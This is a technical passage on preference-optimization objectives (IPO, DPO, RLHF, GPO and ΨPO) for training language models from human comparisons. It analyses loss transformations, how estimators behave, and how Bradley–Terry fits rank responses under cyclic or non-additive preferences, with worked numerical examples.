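where p(y ≻ π) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from π. Since π appears on both sides, this is a condition to satisfy rather than a formula to evaluate. It describes an equilibrium of a game between two copies of the policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as that of self-play in this game.

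In the cyclic example with a uniform π_ref and τ = 1/4, offline IPO with a uniform μ gives a, b and c probabilities of 21.2%, 31.6% and 47.2%. Online IPO gives 20.7%, 37.7% and 41.6%. Response b gains because it usually beats c, which the policy produces more often than μ does. In the blue-sky example, where Bradley–Terry holds and preferences are moderate, switching from offline to online IPO changes each probability by less than half a percentage point.

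A variant called IPO-MD samples from a mixture of the current policy and π_ref, formed by taking a weighted average of their logits at each token. It is the same as online IPO when π_ref has no weight, and becomes IPO against a fixed opponent when π_ref has all the weight.

Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of several methods on summarization, using a 770-million-parameter policy and a larger language model as judge. The judge preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's in 61% of comparisons, and to those from reinforcement learning on a fitted reward in 79%. IPO and IPO-MD were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers chose τ and the best checkpoint separately for IPO and DPO, so IPO's advantage isn't just a result of comparing them at the same τ. When τ was large, IPO's performance fell much faster than DPO's, as expected from its stronger regularization.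 All the results come from one task and one judge, and the researchers call for tests on larger conversational models.

Sampling from the policy can also make training unstable. Chen and colleagues study a process that solves IPO completely in each round and uses the result to update μ and π_ref for the next. They prove that when preferences are cyclic, large updates combined with mostly on-policy sampling can cause endless oscillation. In the cyclic example at τ = 0.05, with π_ref kept uniform and each round's policy used as the next μ, the most common response is c in the first round, then b, then a, then c again. Online IPO takes one gradient step on each batch before sampling again, so it doesn't jump straight to a new optimum.

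When preferences form a consistent ranking, the policy can collapse onto one response if each round's policy becomes the next π_ref, because the log-ratio gaps accumulate. In the blue-sky example at τ = 1/4, each round multiplies the odds of A against B by at least 1.37, whatever the mix of opponents. After ten rounds the odds have grown at least 22-fold, even though each round had its own KL penalty. Chen and colleagues also identify settings that guarantee convergence; these limit how strongly each round's policy feeds into the next.

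## Learning a transformed probability from single labels

IPO can learn from single labels because its score is an average of preference probabilities, and labels average to those probabilities. This doesn't work for a curved Ψ. Each label is 0 or 1, so transforming the labels gives only Ψ(0) or Ψ(1), and the average of those values is generally not Ψ of the preference probability. A developer who wants a curved Ψ must either fit a model of the preference probability or choose a training loss that is minimized at the transformed probability.

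### Applying Ψ to the labels

Let the label I be 1 if a rater prefers y to y' and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of raters who prefer y. If a developer puts Ψ(I) in the ΨPO objective in place of Ψ(p), its average is

E[Ψ(I)] = p·Ψ(1) + (1 − p)·Ψ(0) = Ψ(0) + (Ψ(1) − Ψ(0))·p.

This is linear in p for any Ψ. By the rescaling rule, every bounded Ψ that isn't constant has the same optimal policy as the identity with τ divided by Ψ(1) − Ψ(0). The step function, which should count only majorities, becomes the plain win probability. The arcsine loses its shape too. Its range is 3.14, so at its matched strength of τ = 1/2 it becomes the identity at τ ≈ 0.16. This is below the identity's matched value of 0.25, so the policy also moves further than intended. The logit of a label is plus or minus infinity, so its average is undefined whenever raters disagree.

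Moving the labels away from 0 and 1 doesn't help. If wins count as 0.9 and losses as 0.1, the logits are 2.2 and −2.2, and their average is 2.2·(2p − 1), which is again the identity up to scale and shift. Label smoothing in the DPO loss works differently because it takes the logit of the averaged labels instead of averaging their logits. At p = 0.8, this gives 1.05 instead of 1.32.

### Several labels per pair

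Suppose raters give n independent labels on the same pair and k of them favour y. An estimator assigns a value t_k to each possible k, since the order of the labels carries no information about p. Its average value is

Σ_k t_k·C(n, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of n. This is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Conversely, the n + 1 terms are linearly independent, so some choice of the t_k produces any such polynomial. *V-ECE* (2026) gives this proof and credits the result to Halmos (1946). With n labels per pair, a developer can therefore estimate Ψ(p) without bias, meaning correctly on average, only if Ψ is a polynomial of degree at most n.

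For example, Ψ(q) = q² needs at least two labels, because squaring a single label of 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged. If k of n labels favour y, the unbiased estimate is k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)), the share of label pairs in which both labels favour y. *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for any power. Squaring the observed share k/n instead overestimates p² by p(1 − p)/n on average. At p = 0.8 with two labels, it averages 0.72 instead of the correct 0.64.

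The logit, the logarithm, the arcsine and the step function are not polynomials, so no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of any of them. The logit, for example, goes to infinity as p approaches 1, while a polynomial stays finite. *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems* (2016) cites the odds p/(1 − p) as another example.

A small bias might be acceptable. A common correction adds half a win and half a loss, giving the finite estimate log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)). With three labels per pair, this estimate averages 0.37 at p = 0.6, where the true logit is 0.41, and 1.90 at p = 0.99, where the true logit is 4.60. The average is therefore 5.2 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.6. That ratio is 11.3 for the true logit and 4.9 for the identity (measured from p = ½), so with three labels the corrected logit behaves almost like the identity.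 Even with ten labels, the corrected logit averages only 2.93 at p = 0.99.

Deciding after each label whether to collect another doesn't remove the problem if there is a maximum number of labels. *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (2016) proves that the average of the estimate is still a polynomial in p. Without a maximum, unbiased estimates of the logit exist. One simple method is to collect labels for the pair until both responses have won at least once. If y wins the first k comparisons and then loses, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. If y' wins the first k and then loses, the estimate is minus that sum. The estimate includes +1/j when y wins the first j comparisons, which has probability p^j, so the positive terms contribute the sum of p^j/j over all j, or −log(1 − p), to the average. The negative terms contribute log p in the same way, so the average is log(p/(1 −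 p)).

This takes about 3 labels on average at p = 0.6 and 100 at p = 0.99, and it never stops if all raters agree. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) gives sequential estimates that also keep the variance below a chosen target for every p between 0 and 1. *A debiased Bernoulli factory and unbiased estimation of a probability* (2025) covers a wider class of functions, using a random number of labels with no upper limit. These methods are impractical for a fixed dataset with one label per pair.

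### Fitting a model of the preference probability

The usual solution is to train a model to predict p from all the comparisons, then apply Ψ to its predictions. Zhang and Ranganath describe either averaging the transformed predictions over sampled opponents or training a model to predict that average directly, which avoids sampling opponents while the policy trains. RLHF is a special case. It predicts p as the logistic function of a fitted reward gap, and its Ψ, the logit, turns the prediction back into that gap.

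Ψ also transforms the model's errors. If the model predicts 0.98 when the true preference is 0.99, the logit falls by 0.70. An error of the same size at a true preference of 0.6 changes the logit by only 0.04. Errors that average to zero can still bias the average logit. If the model predicts 0.985 for half of the pairs whose true preference is 0.99 and 0.995 for the rest, the identity averages to the correct 0.99, but the logit averages 4.74 instead of 4.60. Because the logit is steepest near 0 and 1, it most magnifies errors in the predictions that are hardest to check, since distinguishing 0.99 from 0.999 takes hundreds of labels.

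### How a loss implies a transformation

A training loss can also produce a transformed probability without computing Ψ. Tang and colleagues call their family of such losses generalized preference optimization (GPO). They treat reward learning as classification, where the input is a pair of responses, the label is the winner and the prediction is a reward gap. Any standard classification loss f can then train a reward model. Replacing the reward gap with the scaled log-ratio gap h = τρ gives a loss f(h) that trains the policy directly. They prove that the policy that minimizes this loss is the KL-regularized optimum for the reward that minimizes the classification loss, which generalizes the link between DPO and RLHF.

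To see what a loss teaches the policy, take a single isolated pair. A share p of the labels favours y and contributes f(h), and the rest contribute f(−h). The average loss is p·f(h) + (1 − p)·f(−h), and setting its derivative to zero gives

**p·f'(h) = (1 − p)·f'(−h)**.

The expected logistic loss is lowest when σ(h) = p, as shown earlier for DPO, so h = logit(p). For the squared loss (h − 1)², the minimum satisfies p(h − 1) = (1 − p)(−h − 1), which simplifies to h = 2p − 1. For the exponential loss, the minimum satisfies p·e^(−h) = (1 − p)·e^h, so h = logit(p)/2.

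The hinge loss has a corner, so it needs a separate argument. Between h = −1 and h = 1 its average is the line 1 + (1 − 2p)·h, so the minimum is at h = 1 if a majority prefers y and at h = −1 if a majority prefers y'. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), another method for training on comparisons, uses this loss.

The table lists the six losses that Tang and colleagues consider. The last column gives the best h at p = 0.99 divided by the best h at p = 0.6.

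| Loss | f(h) | Best h for an isolated pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−h)) | logit(p) | 11.3 |
| Squared (IPO) | (h − 1)² | 2p − 1 | 4.9 |
| Exponential | e^(−h) | ½·logit(p) | 11.3 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − h) | sign of p − ½ | 1 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − h)² | 2p − 1 | 4.9 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^h)² | logit(p) | 11.3 |

On an isolated pair, the exponential loss has the same optimum as the logistic loss with τ doubled. The Savage loss shares the logistic loss's optimum at the same τ, but it is not convex and never exceeds 1. It barely corrects pairs that the policy badly misranks, because its slope is nearly zero there. The scale of the squared loss varies between papers. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, write IPO as (h − ½)², which matches the original IPO loss. The version in the table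 needs twice the τ to give the same policy.

We can use the same reasoning to derive a loss from a transformation. Let F be the function that turns the best h back into p. A loss with slope −F(−h) satisfies the condition above exactly when F(h) = p. For instance, the arcsine shifted to be zero at p = 1/2 is arcsin(2p − 1), so F(h) = (1 + sin h)/2. The loss is then −(h + cos h)/2 for h between −π/2 and π/2. Outside that range, it continues as a flat line to the right and a line of slope −1 to the left.

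This construction requires a transformation that changes sign when p becomes 1 − p, because swapping the two responses must turn h into −h. The logarithm doesn't satisfy this, but with only two responses, the logarithm at a given τ has the same ΨPO optimum as the logit at 2τ, so a loss on the gap can reproduce that optimum too.

This does not contradict the polynomial result. For any fixed h, the loss is linear in the labels, so single labels estimate its average without bias. The nonlinearity comes from minimizing the loss after pooling the labels. If k of the n labels on an isolated pair favor the first response, the best h is the transformation of k/n, which is a biased estimate of the transformed p. With one label under the logistic loss, the best h is infinite. A network that treats similar pairs alike pools their labels, and the policy then acts as the fitted model of p.

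### Mislabelled comparisons

Wrong labels affect these transformations differently. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the share of labels favouring y becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Under the squared loss, the best h for every isolated pair is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so the errors act like a larger τ. Under the hinge loss, the best h stays the same as long as ε is below one half. Under the logistic loss, the best h shrinks proportionally more for strong preferences than for weak ones. With a quarter of labels flipped, a preference of 0.99 appears as 0.745 and one of 0.6 as 0.55. The ratio in the table then falls from 11.3 to 5.3, close to the identity's 4.9.

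That much noise is plausible, since Im and Li cite reports that more than 25% of the labels are noisy in popular datasets such as HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons. They also prove that, with enough samples and clearly separated preferences, a policy trained for a limited number of steps can rank nearly all new pairs correctly even when ε is fairly close to one half. The proof covers a broad class of GPO losses and assumes a simplified model of the data. It guarantees only the sign of h, so the policy may not distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

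### Proper losses and models of choice

Statisticians call a loss for probability forecasts proper if reporting the true probability minimizes the average loss. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to split the DPO loss into two parts. A choice function F turns the gap into a predicted probability that the rater picks y, and a proper loss scores the prediction. DPO uses the logistic function for F and the negative log-probability of the observed choice as the proper loss.

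This explains the table's duplicate entries. The squared error of the logistic prediction, (1 − σ(h))², is the Savage loss, which has the same optimum as DPO because F is the same. If F is instead the line (1 + h)/2, clipped to [0, 1], the squared error is a quarter of the truncated squared loss for h ≥ −1, and the best h is again 2p − 1. (Below −1, the squared error stays at 1 while the truncated squared loss keeps growing.) On an isolated pair, the transformation depends on F, and the proper loss affects how training reaches the optimum.

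Zhou and colleagues' main theorem is that any strictly decreasing loss on the gap can be combined with any strictly increasing choice function, because a suitable proper loss always exists. They conclude that developers don't need to justify a loss by a particular model of choice, such as Bradley–Terry, and that the loss doesn't need to be convex.

Under some choice functions, the fitted gap from ordinary training doesn't recover raters' proportions. The theorem's proper loss may score the two outcomes by different rules, but ordinary training applies the same f to whichever response wins. The best h for a given proportion therefore depends only on f. Suppose 80% of raters prefer y and a developer combines the logistic loss with F(h) = σ(2h). Training gives h = 1.39, which F converts to a prediction of 94%.

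The theorem also excludes IPO's squared loss, which rises again once h passes its target. Zhou and colleagues note that such losses can cause optimization problems known from classification. Removing the rising part gives the truncated squared loss, but then τ no longer sets an upper limit on how far the policy moves. For example, with one label for each pair in the ranking a, b, c, the squared loss has a single optimum, where h is 2/3 for each neighbouring pair and 4/3 for a over c. The truncated loss is zero for every policy where h is at least 1 for both neighbouring pairs.

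Zhou and colleagues tested a non-convex loss by training a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with a variant of the exponential loss that levels off at a constant a for pairs that the policy ranks very wrongly. In comparisons with ordinary exponential training, judged by a language model, the variant won 54.5% of the time with a = 6, 53.0% with a = 3 and 44.6% with a = 10, averaged over two runs. These differences are small for so few runs. The levelling-off also changes the optimum. With a = 6, an isolated pair has no finite best h once more than 90% of raters agree, because the limited loss on the few dissenting labels no longer outweighs the gain from widening the gap.

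### When responses share comparisons

The transformations in the table apply to isolated pairs. If raters compare the same responses in several combinations, a policy's gap between A and C must equal its gap between A and B plus its gap between B and C, but the transformed probabilities may not add up this way. Suppose raters compare all three pairs equally often, with p(A ≻ B) = 0.6 and p(B ≻ C) = 0.7 as in the blue-sky example, but with p(A ≻ C) raised to 0.9, which breaks Bradley–Terry. ΨPO with a uniform μ averages each response's transformed probabilities over its opponents and takes the differences between those averages. The table compares those differences with the values of h that minimize each loss.

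| Pair | logit(p) | Logistic fit | Averaged logits | 2p − 1 | Squared fit | Averaged 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A over C | 2.20 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The squared fit equals the average, as Proposition 3 for IPO requires, but the logistic fit does not. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction for rewards. The squared loss recovers the average win probability, up to a constant and a fixed scale, without assumptions about preferences. They give a formula for the logistic loss only under Bradley–Terry.

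No other loss f on the gap h would produce averaged logits. At the minimum, the average over opponents of p·f'(h) − (1 − p)·f'(−h) is zero for each response. To average transformed probabilities, this expression would have to be proportional to h minus the transformed p. Since the expression is linear in p for every f, the transformation must also be linear, which leaves only the squared loss. For the logistic loss, the expression is σ(h) − p, so the errors that average to zero are in probability rather than log-odds.

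In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how far preferences are from Bradley–Terry by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of responses; Bradley–Terry holds exactly when every sum is zero. They prove that DPO's lowest possible loss exceeds that of an unrestricted pairwise model by at most 1/24 of the average squared sum. In the example, the sum is 0.41 + 0.85 − 2.20 = −0.94, the limit is 0.008 and the actual excess is 0.005. A larger network cannot remove the excess, because it comes from the requirement that gaps add up. Their analysis leaves out preferences of exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite.

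The fitted gap for A over C is 0.47 below the true log-odds, even though the excess loss is only 0.005. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned the transformed probabilities, but better evidence that the gaps have the right signs. Wills and colleagues show that the share of labels the policy's gaps predict correctly is below the best possible share by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the example, this bound allows a shortfall of up to 10 percentage points, although all three signs are correct.

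A developer who wants averaged logits when Bradley–Terry doesn't hold therefore needs a model that takes both responses as input and doesn't force the log-odds of A over B and B over C to sum to those of A over C. Wills and colleagues prove that such a model recovers the log-odds of every pair if it minimizes the average logistic loss over the true preferences. Averaging a response's log-odds over the responses it is compared with then gives the logit score that ΨPO requires.

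## Which response wins when Bradley–Terry fails

In the previous example, the logistic fit and the averaged logits gave different gaps between A, B and C but ranked them in the same order. With other preferences, the two can rank different responses first. RLHF and DPO use the logistic fit, while ΨPO with the logit uses the averaged logits, so we can't treat it as equivalent to the other two when Bradley–Terry fails.

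### Three scores for a response

Suppose μ generates both responses in each pair independently. Write p for the preference probability of y over an opponent. Each objective then gives y a score, and the differences between scores approximate the preferences in a particular sense:

| Objective | Score of y | What the score differences fit |
|---|---|---|
| ΨPO with the logit | Average of log(p/(1 − p)) | The log-odds of each pair, by least squares |
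| RLHF and DPO | Reward in the Bradley–Terry fit | The preference probabilities, by KL divergence |
| ΨPO with the identity | Average of p | The margins p − ½, by least squares |

Wills and colleagues prove the first row, and the same argument with p − ½ in place of the log-odds gives the third. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove the second row in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). They show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true preference on a pair and the predicted one, weighted by how often the data compare that pair.

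If Bradley–Terry holds, the first two rows fit the preferences perfectly and give the same scores up to a constant. Otherwise some error remains, and each row distributes it differently among the pairs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 separate preference probabilities, but a reward model has only n − 1 free score gaps to fit them with. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and nine gaps.

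RLHF and DPO share a row because they have the same optimal policy whether or not Bradley–Terry holds, provided that some finite reward minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss (Azar et al., Proposition 4). For any reward r with KL-regularized optimum π_r, τ·log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y) up to a constant, so the DPO loss of π_r equals the Bradley–Terry loss of r. Every policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref is the optimum for some reward. If one of these policies had a lower DPO loss than the RLHF policy, its reward would fit the comparisons better than the best-fitting reward, which is impossible.

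### The fit ranks responses by average win probability

Write r for the rewards in the Bradley–Terry fit. If we raise r(y) slightly, the average loss changes at the rate

μ(y)·E_{z∼μ}[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum this rate is zero, so every response that μ can produce satisfies

**E_{z∼μ}[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_{z∼μ}[p(y ≻ z)]**.

The fitted model may be wrong about every pair, but it predicts each response's average win probability correctly. That is, f(r(y)) = g(y), where g(y) is the identity score and f(t) = E_{z∼μ}[σ(t − r(z))]. The function f is the same for every response and is strictly increasing, since each term in the average increases with t. A response therefore has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher average win probability.

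*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and traces its history. The equation goes back to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford after them, and all of them assumed that the model was true. Anderson and colleagues later stated the ranking result in close to its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF. In voting theory, the average win probability is called the Borda score, after an 18th-century voting rule.

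So with pairs from a single μ, unlimited data and a free reward for each response, DPO and IPO raise and lower the same responses relative to one another. IPO does without the Bradley–Terry assumption, as Azar and colleagues say, but under these conditions dropping it changes the spacing between responses and leaves their ranking the same.

We can also say in which direction the spacing changes. The slope of f is an average of σ(1 − σ), which is never more than 1/4, so

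r(y) − r(y') ≥ 4·(g(y) − g(y')) whenever g(y) ≥ g(y').

If DPO uses τ and IPO uses the matched value τ/4, DPO's log-ratio gap on any pair is thus at least as large as IPO's. The two gaps are similar when the fitted rewards are close together, but DPO's is much larger when one response nearly always wins. For example, if one response beats three equally good others 99.9% of the time, its reward exceeds theirs by 6.9, while its average win probability exceeds theirs by only 0.50.

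If π_ref favours a lower-scoring response, DPO may therefore move far enough to overturn that preference where IPO does not.

The ranking result depends on how the developer chooses the pairs. If some responses are mostly compared with strong opponents and others with weak ones, the Bradley–Terry fit still matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins, but only over the opponents it was compared with. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons with strong opponents can then get a higher reward than one that wins 80% against weak ones. This correction for opponent strength is usually desirable, and a raw win rate doesn't provide it.

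### The four-response example

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on four responses with partly cyclic preferences, which they chose themselves. Each entry in the first four columns below is the probability that raters prefer the row's response to the column's. The last three columns are the scores under a uniform μ, with the Bradley–Terry rewards shifted to average zero.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | Average win probability | Average log-odds | Bradley–Terry fit |
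|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.498 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.378 | −1.15 | −0.54 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.438 | −0.27 | −0.28 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.688 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Majorities prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 to y1, so they form a cycle. Response y4 beats each of them three to one and has the highest score in all three columns.

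With a uniform π_ref, the optimal policies at matched strengths are:

| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (IPO), τ = 1/4 | 22.0% | 13.6% | 17.3% | 47.1% |
| Bradley–Terry fit (RLHF and DPO), τ = 1 | 21.2% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| Logit ΨPO, τ = 1 | 35.2% | 6.1% | 14.7% | 44.0% |

DPO's policy is much closer to IPO's than to the logit objective's. The single preference of 0.99 explains the difference. It adds 4.6 to y1's total log-odds, more than y4 gets from its three wins combined. But it counts for only 0.24 more than a win at 0.75 in the average win probability, which determines the fit's ranking.

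These results disagree with Azar and colleagues, who report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y4 as the best response and DPO picks y1. Lowering τ only widens the gaps between rewards and can't change their order. With the printed probabilities and uniform comparisons, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss at τ = 0.1 gives y4 a probability above 99.9%, compared with 78% under IPO and 90% under ΨPO with the logit. Azar and colleagues' only explanation is that y1's win rate of 0.99 against y2 heavily skews the preference in y1's favour. That win rate does raise y1's average log-odds a lot, but y4's average is still higher, at 0.82 to y1's 0.60.

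The reasoning would be correct for ΨPO with the logit if one entry were slightly more extreme. The log-odds of 0.75 are log 3. Response y4 has three such wins, and y1 has two such losses plus its win over y2, so y1 takes the lead when the log-odds of that win exceed 5·log 3 = log 243, which means a preference probability above 243/244, or about 0.996. At 0.999, the average log-odds are 1.18 for y1 and 0.82 for y4, although raters prefer y4 to y1 three to one.

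The other two objectives never make this switch. Even if y1 always beat y2, its average win probability would be 0.5, below y4's 0.688, and the Bradley–Terry fit must give the same ranking. The example therefore shows a weakness of the logit transformation that DPO doesn't share.

### When the majority's favourite loses

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response. In the four-response example, all three objectives selected the Condorcet winner, y4, but in other cases all three can select a response that isn't the Condorcet winner.

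Suppose a prompt asks for a birthday message. Response A is a joke. Response B is a sincere message, and C is the same message with a spelling mistake in the name. Raters are almost evenly split between jokes and sincerity, so A beats B and C with probability 0.51 each. Nearly everyone prefers the correct spelling, so B beats C with probability 0.99. With a uniform μ, the scores are:

| Score | A | B | C |
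|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.507 | 0.660 | 0.333 |
| Average log-odds | 0.03 | 1.52 | −1.55 |
| Bradley–Terry fit | 0.03 | 0.72 | −0.75 |
| Majority threshold | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest score in the first three rows. B gets most of its advantage from beating a flawed copy of itself. The Bradley–Terry fit predicts that 33% of raters prefer A to B, but 51% actually do.

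This example belongs to a family from *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022). Elo is the rating system used in chess, and when every pair is weighted equally, its long-run ratings are the Bradley–Terry fit. In these examples, player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ, both above one half. The game is therefore transitive, but it is generally not additive, meaning that the log-odds of 1 beating 2 and of 2 beating 3 don't sum to the log-odds of 1 beating 3. Bertrand and colleagues computed the ratings over a grid of values of γ and δ and found a large region where player 2 is rated above player 1.

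The ranking result gives the exact boundary of that region. Player 1's two win probabilities add up to 2γ and player 2's to 1 − γ + δ, so the Bradley–Terry fit and the identity both put player 2 first when

δ > 3γ − 1.

At γ = 0.51, any δ above 0.53 is enough to cause the mistake, but at γ = 2/3 or more, it can't happen under either objective. Under the average log-odds, player 2 comes first when the odds of δ exceed the cube of the odds of γ. This includes every case where the other two objectives go wrong, and some where they don't. If 80% of raters preferred the joke to either version of the sincere message, the average log-odds would still put B ahead of A, by 1.07 to 0.92.

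Azar and colleagues cite this work when they warn that maximizing the Elo score can have counter-intuitive effects even when preferences are transitive. They use "Elo score" to mean the logit of a preference, whereas in Bertrand and colleagues' example it means a fitted rating. The two meanings agree under Bradley–Terry but not in that example. A different method in the same literature, m-Elo, uses the average log-odds for the transitive part of a game and adds terms for cycles.

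Whether B is the wrong choice depends on what the score is for. If a developer wants the response most likely to beat a random draw from μ, B is the right choice because it wins 66% of the time, while A wins 51%. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and report the classic complaint that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. In the birthday example, however, B's broad acceptability is mostly due to which alternatives μ happened to produce. The margins against A are also only 1%, so choosing B would disappoint hardly more raters than choosing A.

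### The comparison distribution can decide the winner

If μ never produced C, A would have the highest score under all three objectives. A keeps its lead under the identity and the Bradley–Terry fit only if μ produces C less than about 2% of the time, and under the average log-odds only if μ produces it less than 0.9% of the time. A response can thus determine which of two others the policy favours, even if nobody proposes to deploy it.

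Halpern and colleagues discuss a related problem that they consider especially natural for language models, which tend to produce the same answer in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The Borda rule is sensitive to such near-duplicates, and therefore so is the Bradley–Terry fit. Adding ten paraphrases of C to the sampled responses would raise B's score relative to A's, even though the paraphrases contain no new information about whether people prefer jokes.

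When preferences form a cycle, μ can decide the entire order. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. In this example of Condorcet's paradox, every rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under a uniform μ, all three responses have equal scores for every Ψ, so the policy stays at π_ref. If μ produces A half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, C comes first under all three objectives because it beats the most common opponent. If μ produces B half the time instead, A comes first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses Condorcet's paradox to make the point that the reward fitted in RLHF depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons.

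The same thing happens in the four-response example. Suppose μ produces y2 more often than the uniform 25% and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three responses. Under the identity and the Bradley–Terry fit, y1 overtakes y4 once y2's share exceeds 58%. Under the average log-odds, 30% is enough. Azar and colleagues report no such skew in their experiment.

When Bradley–Terry holds, all three objectives rank responses by reward under every μ. So if a developer collects comparisons from two different sampling distributions and the fits produce clearly different rankings, that is evidence against Bradley–Terry, provided both datasets are large enough.

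### Transformations that always find a Condorcet winner

The last row of the birthday table uses the step function, counting a response's tie with itself as half a win. A gets full credit against both opponents and comes first. Any Condorcet winner comes first under the step function, as long as μ gives every response some probability, because every other response loses to it.

Because the threshold ignores margins, a two-point difference between the shares of raters who prefer A and B puts A ahead by a third of the full scale in the birthday example. Identifying the majority's preference reliably also takes a lot of data. If a developer collected 101 labels comparing A with B, there would be about a 42% chance that most of them favoured B. Reducing that chance below 5% would take nearly 7,000 labels.

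Many developers already apply a threshold before training. Halpern and colleagues note that prominent deployments reduce the labels on each pair to a single majority vote and treat disagreement as noise. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the resulting labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. ΨPO with the step function gives the same ranking under a uniform μ.

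But majority labels bring back the problem of false certainty. A Condorcet winner never loses a comparison labelled by majority vote, so Ford's condition fails, and DPO trained to convergence gives that response all the probability at every τ. In the birthday example, the joke would get 100% because 51% of raters prefer it. With the same labels and τ = 1/4, IPO would give 75% to A, 20% to B and 5% to C.

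A continuous Ψ can guarantee that the Condorcet winner comes first only if it is flat above one half. When γ is just above one half in Bertrand and colleagues' example, all the results of player 1, the Condorcet winner, are worth about Ψ(½). Player 2 gets about Ψ(½) from its near-tie with player 1 but Ψ(δ) from its win over player 3, so it comes first whenever Ψ(δ) is greater than Ψ(½).

The identity capped at one half, Ψ(q) = min(q, ½), meets this condition. A Condorcet winner scores ½, the maximum, and every other response scores less because it loses to the winner. Unlike the threshold, the capped identity takes the size of defeats into account. In the birthday example, A scores 0.500 and B scores 0.497, so the policy ranks A first but treats the two almost equally, which fits the nearly even vote.

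The cap also has drawbacks. It ignores the margin of a win, so two responses that tie with each other and beat everything else get the same score, even if one beats the others narrowly and the other beats them overwhelmingly. Like the threshold, it requires a fitted model of the preference probabilities and can't be applied to single labels.

When there is no Condorcet winner, none of these transformations determines which response is best. Another approach uses an opponent that adapts to the policy instead of one drawn from a fixed μ.

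### What a misspecified fit recovers

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the data. For the four-response example, we can convert the score gaps back into predicted preference probabilities and compare them with the true ones:

| Pair | True preference | Bradley–Terry fit | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| y1 over y3 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
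| y1 over y4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| y2 over y3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| y2 over y4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| y3 over y4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each method does better on the measure it minimizes. The fit has the lower average KL divergence per pair (0.14, against 0.19 for the average log-odds), while the average log-odds have the lower average squared error in log-odds (2.9, against 3.4 for the fit). The average log-odds are more accurate on the most lopsided pair but less accurate on most of the moderate ones.

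Both methods put y1 above y3 and y3 above y2, contradicting two of the six majorities. Because of the cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one majority, but the order y4, y1, y2, y3 would contradict only one. y2 loses so heavily to y1 that both methods score it below y3, although three quarters of raters prefer y2 to y3.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove these errors. Pukdee and colleagues showed this with synthetic data on 16 items. They took preferences that followed Bradley–Terry and altered them so that the model no longer held but the best-fitting rewards stayed the same. They then trained a small network on samples from both versions. With the altered preferences, the typical error in the rewards fell from 0.25 with 128 comparisons to 0.07 with 131,072, much as it did with the original preferences. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell only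 from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, while with the original preferences it fell from 6.9 to 2.8. So stable rewards from a large dataset are not evidence that Bradley–Terry holds.

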